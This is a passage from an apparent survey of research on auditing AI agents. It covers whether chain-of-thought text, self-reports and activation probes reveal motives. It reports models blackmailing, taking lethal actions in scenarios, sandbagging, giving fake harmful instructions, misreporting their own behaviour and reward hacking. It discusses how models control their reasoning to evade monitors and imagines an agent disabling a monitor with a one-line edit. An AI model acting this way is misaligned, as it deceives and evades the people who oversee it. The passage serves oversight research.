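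Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, the fewest of any category, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% rate, an importance of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as an email threatening to reveal an affair, were harder to remove and had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences were closer to a rationalisation than a cause.

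This is good evidence about the sentences but weaker evidence about the motive, because deleting "my survival takes precedence" leaves the threat to the model in the prompt, and the model may respond to the threat without writing about it. To test that, researchers would have to edit the threat, as in the arithmetic test.

The effect of changing the text also depends on how researchers change it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from another transcript had almost no effect on the outcome. When they instead sampled many continuations from the model and kept one that expressed the same idea, the effect was much larger, and for some targets it eliminated blackmail. A handwritten sentence often doesn't fit what comes before it, and the model ignores it or quickly overrides it.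 So even if inserting a handwritten sentence changes nothing, the agent's reasoning may still influence its actions.

Macar and colleagues also studied reasoning that omits a hint. They picked 40 questions on which a model chose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often when given the hint. For each question, they found a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt without any hint, had the model finish it 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer excerpts.

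The model chose the hinted answer more and more often as the pasted reasoning got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. This suggests that the reasoning helped produce the answer, since otherwise pasting it in should have had no effect. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check. (Across the full set of transcripts, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.) The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". It is a partial record in the sense above, because the text helped to produce the answer but left out the hint that had biased the text.

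They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, but changing only the name on a CV changed which points Qwen3-8B raised. Some of those points, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, made rejection more likely.

### The filler control

Interfering with the text can change an action for reasons that have little to do with the text's content. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. The paper's main model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without written reasoning. When it should have stayed silent, it spoke 23.2% of the time with reasoning and 98.9% of the time without it.

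One way to test whether the reasoning matters is to cut it off halfway, which changed 27.7% of the decisions. When Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% of the decisions changed. Almost all the changes were towards speaking, which is what the model does when it doesn't reason at all. Much of the 27.7% may therefore come from breaking the usual format and pushing the model back towards this default, rather than from the model's reliance on its reasoning.

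They use the difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, as their estimate of what the content contributes. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning holds the model closer to its original decision than filler does. The estimate is rough because filler also removes everything the model had worked out, so some of the 40.3% could be due to lost content, and because the comparison leaves out whatever the second half of the reasoning contributes. But the control is easy to run, and without it an investigator who deletes an agent's reasoning and sees a different action can't tell whether the change came from losing the content or only from the disruption.

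The same problem undermined an attempt to train the model to be more faithful. Mendi and Bent gave it extra reward for a correct decision that changed when they cut its reasoning short. In three training runs, the filler-controlled difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, no better than the 12.6 they started with. They suggest that the model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Three runs with a reward for accuracy alone gave 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0, so comparing one run of each could have made either reward look better.

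### Answers decoded before the reasoning

If the text justifies a choice the model has already made, that choice should be present in the network before the first word of reasoning. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such choices in five small models that had not been trained as reasoning models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from some premises. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations at that colon.

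Each result is an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction.

A probe may predict an answer that the model hasn't settled on. Cox and colleagues therefore steered the models by pushing their activations towards the opposite answer, which flipped more than half of the answers. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one puzzle, Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model concluded from this that Ada had finished above Mel, and agreed that Ada came first. In other cases the model reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that contradicted its reasoning. The experiment shows that what the probe detects can influence the answer. But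 because the researchers steered the models throughout the reasoning, and not only at the colon, it doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

In another of their experiments, replacing the reasoning on anachronisms with three dots changed the answer in only 2% to 14% of cases, as one would expect if the reasoning were superfluous. Replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed the answer in 52% to 78% of cases, so the models often followed the text when it was wrong, even though they could manage without it. Cox and colleagues describe their models as having limited sensitivity to the reasoning, which fits the first result much better than the second.

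They also tested one reasoning-trained model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task. Mendi and Bent found similar results. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted their assistant's decision with an AUC of 0.66, while a simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.63. The probe's AUC stayed near its starting level through three quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.98 at the end. When they trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the start, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one. However, they found a modest early signal in the original model when they used complete conversations instead of shortened ones.

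### When a model can't do without the text

This suggests that reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues developed this point in 2025, starting from the fact that a network has a fixed number of layers and so can perform only so many steps in sequence for each token. If a calculation needs more steps, the result from the last layer has to get back to the first layer, and it can do so only as a token in the text. A model that needs the text in this way can't leave out the essential steps without failing at the task.

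Anthropic acknowledged that its hint questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and said that a model might be less able to leave out its true reasoning on a harder task. The low rates measured in 2025 therefore don't show how much an agent would reveal while working out a long attack on a computer system.

An investigator can test whether an agent needed its written reasoning by running it without that reasoning. If the agent can no longer do what it did, it probably needed the text. The loss of ability has to be large, because a benefit from reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that the answer forms during the reasoning. Written reasoning improved Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on logical deduction and about 12 on anachronisms. Before the model wrote any reasoning, a probe could predict its answers with an AUC of 0.78 on the logic questions and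 a perfect 1.00 on the anachronisms.

The necessity argument also may not apply to easy acts, and many harmful acts are easy. An agent that weakens a monitor by changing one line may not need to write anything first. Even when an agent needs text to work out how to do something, it may not need any to work out why. It could write a ten-step plan for getting around an access control without mentioning its motive, because the steps are the difficult part. So the text tends to be better evidence about an agent's plan than about its goal, which makes it less useful when the rival strategies on the list differ mainly in their goals.

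### Whether the tokens are thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating a model's reasoning tokens as thoughts. The model produces these tokens because they tended to lead to good final answers in training, and this training doesn't require the words to mean to the model what they mean to an English reader. Writing "Wait, let me check" may help the model whether or not it actually checks anything. On this view, someone who reads the transcript as a record of the model's thinking is relying on its resemblance to human speech.

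The objection is a good reason not to accept a sentence in a transcript as a true account of why the model acted. Model forensics can still use the text, because investigators don't have to assume that it describes the network's inner workings. Macar and colleagues point out that text can cause behaviour without straightforwardly explaining the model's internals. The model generates its next action from that text, and in their hint experiment the pasted reasoning changed answers whether or not it counted as thinking.

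The text is also a good source of hypotheses. For example, Aditya and Gerson got the idea for their edits from R1's wavering in the arithmetic test. R1 sandbagged less after the edits, and that change in its actions would be real even if its "confusion" were only a pattern in its words.

### How far models can shape their reasoning

The omissions described so far could all have been accidental. But a model that could control what it writes in its reasoning could also leave out incriminating material on purpose. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026), Chen, McCarthy and colleagues introduced a benchmark called CoT-Control to measure this ability. It gives models problems to solve along with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. Models followed such instructions much less reliably in their reasoning than in their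 answers. When told to avoid a word in its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time.

OpenAI worked with the researchers and presented the result under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. It also committed to tracking how well its models can control their chains of thought, from GPT-5.4 onwards.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a warning that misbehaviour was harder to detect from its chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also seems to have much more control over its reasoning. The news site Forkast gives figures of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

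OpenAI concludes that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it concerns Astra's capability rather than its unprompted behavior. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside apparently unrelated text. It infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as the necessity argument would predict.

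This makes a clean transcript less useful to an investigator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model's reasoning reveals deliberate misbehaviour in 90% of the runs where it occurs, another's does so in 60%, and neither model's reasoning ever looks incriminating when the model is innocent. A clean transcript then divides the odds of deliberate misbehaviour by 10 for the first model but only by 2.5 for the second. An incriminating transcript would be equally strong evidence in both cases.

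Astra's architecture could also weaken the necessity argument. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This lets a network perform more steps without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. They were less worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

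## Asking an agent about its own strategy

An investigator can also question the agent directly, which takes much less compute than rerunning it hundreds of times. But a model can give a fluent account of its motives without using any information about itself, because its training text is full of explanations of why people and AI systems act as they do.

What information it would need depends on the question. After the agent has broken the monitor, an investigator might ask:

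- "Why did you do that?" This is about the cause of a past action. To do better than guess, the model needs some trace of the computation behind the edit. While the conversation lasts, the network can use the activations for its earlier text. If the software shortens the history, as Codex does with long conversations, part of that trace is gone.
- "What do you believe now?" This is about the model's present state, such as whether it assumes that nobody reads the logs. The information has to be in the activations while the model answers, and it has to influence the words.
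- "What would you do?" This is about the strategy itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, suggest that no single pass through the network represents the answer. A rate of behaviour across many situations exists only in the sense that the model's weights would produce it if those situations came up. The model would have to imagine them one by one, or have learned the rate as a fact about itself.

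### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists have long studied how people explain their own choices. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who inspected four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had mattered.

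Nisbett and Wilson also compared participants' explanations with the guesses of outside observers who knew only the situation, and found them much alike. The participants therefore seemed to be applying common theories about why people do things rather than observing the causes of their own choices. Such theories are often right, so even an accurate explanation doesn't prove that someone observed the cause.

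Ericsson and Simon, who studied verbal reports in the 1980s, were more optimistic about some of them. People who think aloud during a task can report what is in their short-term memory at that moment. If a researcher asks them afterwards why they did something, they often have to infer the answer. An AI agent's chain of thought is the nearest equivalent of thinking aloud, and a later interview is closest to asking why afterwards. The analogy is loose because an agent's earlier text doesn't fade from its prompt the way a memory does.

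### Predicting one's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar again used outside observers. They measured how often models showed behaviours such as discrimination, lying under pressure and blackmail under various conditions, and asked the models to predict those rates. The study had nine evaluations and 12 entries: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three tested both with and without reasoning.

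In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model answers multiple-choice questions and the user then insists that a different option is correct. Each school or university subject is one condition, and its measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. For each subject, the researchers ask the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A model that gives the same prediction for every subject also scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did so because it predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

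The table gives average correlations over all models and evaluations with usable data.

| Who makes the prediction | What they are given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The same description | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates under other conditions | +0.19 |
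| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself, averaged | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Nobody: the other models' measured rates, averaged | Nothing | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the margin of error, so replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general" does not seem to worsen the result. The reworded question is the generic-subject control, which serves much the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers.

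The +0.35 is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each and gives the group an advantage over any single model. A fairer test is whether one model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. They correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. If the answers came from self-knowledge, the gap should be much larger.

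A low correlation can also arise because the measured rates are too noisy for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach. If *V* is the variance of the true rates across conditions and *E* is the variance due to measurement error, then

ceiling = √(*V* / (*V* + *E*))

Suppose the true rates average around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so *V* = 0.01. With 20 questions per condition, *E* = 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125, and the ceiling is √(0.01 / 0.0225), or about 0.67. Someone who knew every true rate would average no more than that. With 100 questions per condition, the ceiling rises to 0.89. The researchers discarded cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the remaining cases, self-predictions based on the exact items typically reached only 27% of the ceiling.

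A test of self-knowledge also requires the model's behaviour to be distinctive. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is particular to a model as 1 − (*r* / *c*)², where *r* is how well other models' behaviour predicts this model's and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.45 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 75%. On ordinary exam questions it was only about 4%, because models find the same subjects hard, so a model's failure to predict itself there means little. It was about 97% on a task in which customers press an airline's booking agent to break company policy. Even with the exact items, self-predictions on that task reached only +0.11. However, the models saw only the opening of each conversation, and a long exchange is hard to forecast even for a model that knows itself well.

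After removing what the other models' behaviour predicts, the study still found a small correlation (+0.12) between self-predictions based on the items and the remainder. This might reflect self-knowledge or a general understanding of the test items that the other models lacked. Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing themselves. The estimated difference was +0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

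### The flattering shift

The word "you" did change how high the predictions were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they had the exact items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves when they had only a description, so they weren't just giving smaller numbers whenever the question was about them. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence than the claims they had registered in advance.

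Adding 15 points to every self-report would be a mistake, because the understatement varies between evaluations. The generic question removed most of the average understatement, but answers to it were typically off by 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports. In one evaluation, where models could score higher by choosing an answer they believed to be wrong, self-reports were 2 points too low on average and the generic answers were 31 points too high.

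In the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, models that read the complete prompt still predicted that they would misbehave in nearly 0% of runs, even though some took a lethal action in up to 85% of runs in certain scenarios.

A model might know its true rates but be unwilling to admit them. Survey researchers use list experiments to address this problem in people. Half the respondents get a list of harmless behaviours, the other half get the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many apply to them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people do the sensitive thing, although nobody has admitted to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with their six smaller models on four evaluations. The estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (95% interval −0.09 to +0.10).

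This is some evidence that the models lacked the information, since a model that was only withholding it should have revealed more when its answers were deniable. But a model can also lower its count to look good, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. The one exception they found was Llama 4 Maverick in a test of misuse under pressure. When they asked in slang and added that models do this all the time, it stopped denying everything, and its answers had a correlation of about +0.47 with its behaviour. The same wording didn't work on the other models.

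Anyone who claims that a model knows its own strategy now has several objections to answer:

- Is the behaviour measured reliably enough, and does it differ enough from other models' behaviour, for self-knowledge to make a difference?
- Does the model do better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general?
- Do its answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour, and better than other models' answers do?
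- If researchers trained the model to describe itself, is the description still accurate when they measure its behaviour again after the training?

Most of the positive correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found at first failed at least one of these checks.

### Describing one's character

Predicting exact rates is hard, so a model that fails at it might still have a fair idea of its general character. Contreras (2026) tested this with a questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier work had mostly used personality tests designed for people, so a poor match between a model's answers and its behaviour could have meant that the tests asked about the wrong traits. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers.

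Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers were very stable and grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the same models' responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of these responses for the same traits. The correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings averaged 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

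Guardedness is the most informative case because its human ratings were the most reliable, and models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters put it slightly above average. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, which is 71% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the ratings. But with only 25 models, the interval for verbosity includes zero. Models' self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12).

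Repeating a question is a poor check on a model's honesty or accuracy, because these models gave nearly the same answers every time even though the answers were mostly uninformative. The answers also depended on the question format. When Contreras asked about the same behaviours through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements.

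### Training models to know themselves

Other experiments have found what looks like real self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from the same record of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which they took as evidence that it had access to information about itself that the training data didn't contain. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

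Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report what drives their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options, such as apartments, according to randomly generated weights. The weights might make natural light matter a lot and quiet matter little. The training examples contained only the choices, but when the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered, the answers tracked the trained weights. Further training on such questions made the answers more accurate, even for kinds of decisions the training hadn't covered.

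Because the weights were random, a general theory of how AI assistants behave wouldn't have produced the right answers. This makes Plunkett and colleagues' result much harder to dismiss than an ordinary match between words and behaviour. How the models produced those answers is still uncertain. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls the main worry "causal bypassing". Training that teaches a model to choose bright apartments may separately teach it to say "I value natural light". The statement would then be true, but the model wouldn't have examined its decision process to produce it.

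How an agent arrived at a true answer about itself matters when the situation changes, because a learned statement can stay the same while the behaviour changes. Blandfort and Pawar saw something like this when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of rates they had trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations or to differently framed questions.

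### Injected concepts

To test whether a model can report its present state, researchers need to know what that state is. Anthropic runs this test with concept injection. Researchers record a model's activations in contexts that involve a known concept and extract the pattern associated with that concept. They then add the pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and ask the model whether it notices anything.

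Lindsey (2026) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude models could sometimes notice and name an injected concept. *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a trial with "betrayal" in which Claude Opus 4.1 reported something like an intrusive thought about betrayal that felt disconnected from the conversation. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Noticing the injection is more surprising than naming the concept. A model pushed towards "betrayal" is likely to bring it up anyway, but nothing in the text told the model that this trial contained an injection.

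Lindsey also found that some models could use a record of their earlier intentions to tell their own output from words that researchers had inserted into their responses. This is relevant to asking a model why it acted, because it suggests that the model can sometimes recover information about what it was going to do. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable and dependent on context.

The simplest alternative explanation is that a strong injection disturbs the model and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to anything. *Introspection or entropy?* tests this by checking whether an injection also raises the probability of "yes" on factual questions unrelated to the injected concept. The post concludes that open models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

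*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for any test of introspection. Models must not be able to pass by using cues in the input, and passing must require them to represent their own internal states, beyond doing the task itself. In the paper's experiments, models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, so they may detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is internal. In another type of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

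Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that anything had been injected, although its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI models, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by the same researchers, reports that vague, poetic or technically wrong explanations had similar effects, so the model's answer depended heavily on the prompt's framing but not on whether that framing was true.

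In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on many models for Eleos AI Research, a non-profit concerned with the welfare of AI systems. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection. One complication is that developers' models often deny having mental states as part of how they describe themselves. Shiller considers the question open because the most plausible candidates for introspection are company models whose activations outsiders can't alter. He thinks it is now up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

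### A state that models don't report

An investigator needs an agent to report states that affect what it does, which is more than detecting an arbitrary word by chance. Ferrara (2026) studied such a state in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier identified a "pain direction", a pattern in the activations that distinguishes descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Adding it to the activations could make models choose harmful actions.

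Ferrara injected the direction into three open models from the Llama and Qwen families while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The injection could also alter the text a model wrote, which the model could read when it answered. As a control, he had the model answer with the same altered text in its prompt but without the injection. Any extra accuracy with the injection would have to come from the model's internal state.

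The models almost never named the pain. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't name it in any of 2,880 trials. Ferrara also left the injection on while the models answered. At about the strength used in the original work, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials.

The state nevertheless had a large effect on behaviour. When the large Qwen model was offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16% to 29% under sadness. A probe could also tell the two states apart almost perfectly from the activations just before the report. After additional training, most of the models learned to report the state correctly. The information was therefore available to the models, but at first they didn't use it when asked.

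"Pain" may be the wrong name for what Ferrara injected. When he had the models complete "I feel:", the direction produced words like "guilty" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain, so a model could reasonably not call it pain. But that doesn't explain why the large Qwen model, in its standard form, said in all 17,640 answers that nothing had changed. An investigator who got this denial should barely change their estimate of whether the state is present, since the model gives the same answer either way.

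### How to question an agent

An investigator can copy the conversation at several points, such as just before the edit, just after it and at the end, and put the same question to each copy. This leaves the original run undisturbed and keeps each answer from influencing the next. Copying matters because a question can change what it is meant to measure. Ferrara cites work by Martorell and Bianchi showing that asking a model to rate its state shifts that state.

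Investigators should also vary the wording of the question. Blandfort and Pawar found that describing a discreditable behaviour explicitly could lead a model to deny it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted on average that it would take the extra points for a wrong answer 75% of the time. When the question explained that this meant picking the wrong answer for points, the prediction fell to 0%. It is best to fix the set of wordings in advance, because an investigator who tries twenty and keeps the one that produces a confession learns very little.

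Asking a model to compare situations can produce useful answers in some cases where it would deny the behaviour if asked directly. When the researchers asked models in which of two situations they would be more likely to act, the answers had an average correlation of +0.22 with behaviour, compared with +0.04 for direct questions about rates. Evaluators should still ask the same question about AI agents in general, and score both answers against measured behaviour.

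Kimi K2.5's fundraising email would be a good place to try this. Before showing the model any results, an investigator could ask how often it would disclose the surveillance to the firm's board (88% when measured), a reporter (29%) and landlords (11%). If Kimi predicted 90% for all three, it would have missed how much its disclosure depended on the recipient. Ranking them correctly would be better evidence that it knew its own behavior, unless it gave the same ranking for AI agents in general. A random guess has a one-in-six chance of ranking three recipients correctly, so the investigator would need to ask about many more recipients.

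An agent's answer to "why" can also be tested as a prediction. Suppose Kimi said it had warned investors because they could lose money. If that were true, stating that they faced no financial risk should stop most of the warnings. That edit stopped only about a sixth of them, so the explanation would be at best a small part of the reason.

It is risky to check an agent's self-reports against another language model's ratings instead of measured behaviour. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. The difference was barely statistically significant in a single test, so it may not hold up. If it does, self-reports could look accurate only because they and the judge's ratings reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

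When nobody can measure the behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured rates of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general. This is sensible for ordinary traits, which models tend to share, but on the airline task, where models differed most, the other models' behaviour was no help (−0.09). A hidden aim would probably be just as specific to one model, so an investigator who suspects such an aim can't rely on what is true of AI agents in general.

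## Reading plans and beliefs from an agent's internal activity

Ferrara's models denied being in a state that a probe could read from their activations almost perfectly. An investigator who learns nothing from questioning an agent may therefore still learn something from its internals. How much depends on which of three claims the evidence supports. For the agent that broke the monitor, the claims might be:

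- The activations contain the information that nobody reads the logs, so an instrument can extract it. The information is decodable.
- The agent would have made a different edit if that part of its activations had been different. The agent uses the information.
- Before it writes the edit, the network represents that the log will go quiet, and this shapes the edit. The agent has a plan.

An agent's activations can carry a fact that the agent doesn't use or plan with. If the prompt mentions that nobody reads the logs, the activations will almost certainly carry that fact, because the network has just processed the sentence, but the fact may not have influenced anything. An agent can also use the fact without planning, for example if it writes sloppier code whenever a prompt suggests that nobody is checking. Reading activations can only support the claim that the fact is present, so evidence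 that the agent uses it or plans with it has to come from steering.

### Linear probes

The simplest instrument is a linear probe. Suppose that researchers label the activations from buggy code 1 and those from sound code 0. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer, they look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

close to 1 for the buggy code and close to 0 for the rest. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. An activation goes in, and a probability comes out.

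A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any small training set, so researchers test it on texts they held back. But those texts share any flaw that runs through the whole collection. If most of the buggy examples are long and most of the sound ones short, a probe that detects length will still pass. Testing on material from a different source is safer.

Another control is to train the same kind of classifier on the raw input, such as the words of the prompt. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model worked anything out. The early signal that Mendi and Bent found in their group-chat assistant looks weak because a classifier given only the words did nearly as well. The control should be a simple classifier, because a powerful language model could solve the problem itself from the prompt, and its success wouldn't show whether the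 audited model had solved it too.

### Detecting fake compliance

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) used probes to study a form of strategic behaviour that is hard to recognise from the output. Some models respond to a dangerous request with instructions that sound harmful but don't work. QwQ-32B, for example, explained how to synthesise "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists. Every automatic judge in the study mistook such answers for real compliance. A reader who spots the error still can't tell whether the model was misleading the user or lacked the chemistry knowledge to answer correctly.

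The researchers trained their probes on much simpler material. They instructed models to be honest or dishonest, had them make the same true statement in both cases, and recorded the activations at that statement. They then ran the probe on every token of a new response, including the reasoning, and averaged the scores.

To test this on strategic dishonesty, they needed cases where they knew whether the model was being dishonest. They used school maths problems rewritten in two versions, one about harmless topics and the other, EvilMath, about harmful ones. They first found the problems that a model could solve in the harmless version, then gave it the harmful version of each with a system prompt telling it to stay safe by answering dishonestly. If it got a problem wrong, they counted the answer as deliberately wrong.

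The table compares the probe with GPT-5, which read the model's reasoning and answer and judged whether the model was deceiving the user. The F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of flagged answers that are dishonest) with recall *R* (the share of dishonest answers that are flagged) as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Model | Probe, F1 (%) | GPT-5 reading the text, F1 (%) |
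|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-14B | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 26.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The probes work well on the large models but hardly at all on the small ones. Some of the "deliberately wrong" answers may be unintentional errors, because a model that solves a problem once won't always solve it again. The researchers also chose the best-performing layer for at least some of their results, which tends to overstate how well a probe would work on new data.

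When models were told to fake their answers to outright dangerous requests, the probes flagged over 99% of the fakes in the three 32B models. They also flagged 0.5% to 4.8% of responses to ordinary requests, or 5,000 to 48,000 false alarms per million such responses. This comparison is less informative than EvilMath because a probe that only detected dangerous topics would pass it. In EvilMath, the correct and incorrect answers both concern harmful topics.

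The probe could instead be detecting the instruction to deceive. Panfilov and colleagues therefore trained a version of QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems without any such instruction. The model often solved the problem correctly despite this training, and the probe could still distinguish these answers from the wrong ones.

They also steered QwQ-32B by adding the probe's direction to its activations at each token it generated. Depending on the sign, this cut the share of deliberately wrong EvilMath answers to 5% or raised it to 96%. The decrease is much better evidence than the increase that the model uses what the probe detects. Almost any damage to a network makes it worse at maths, but random damage wouldn't make it solve problems it had been getting wrong.

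Probes may not catch what the chain of thought leaves out. GPT-5 did about as well as the probe by reading the text, so the models apparently wrote down their intention to deceive, and the probe's score included the tokens where they did so. Panfilov and colleagues report that their probes' performance collapsed on models with unfaithful chains of thought. On this evidence, a probe can replace a careful reader with less compute, but it may fail in the same cases.

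### Reward hacking and labelled features

Reward hacking means getting a high score by a method that defeats the purpose of the task, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the code. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) looks for signs of it in a model's activations while the model is still writing. The paper focuses on fine-tuned models, whose reward hacking is hard to detect from the final output alone. An alarm during generation could also stop an agent before it runs a command.

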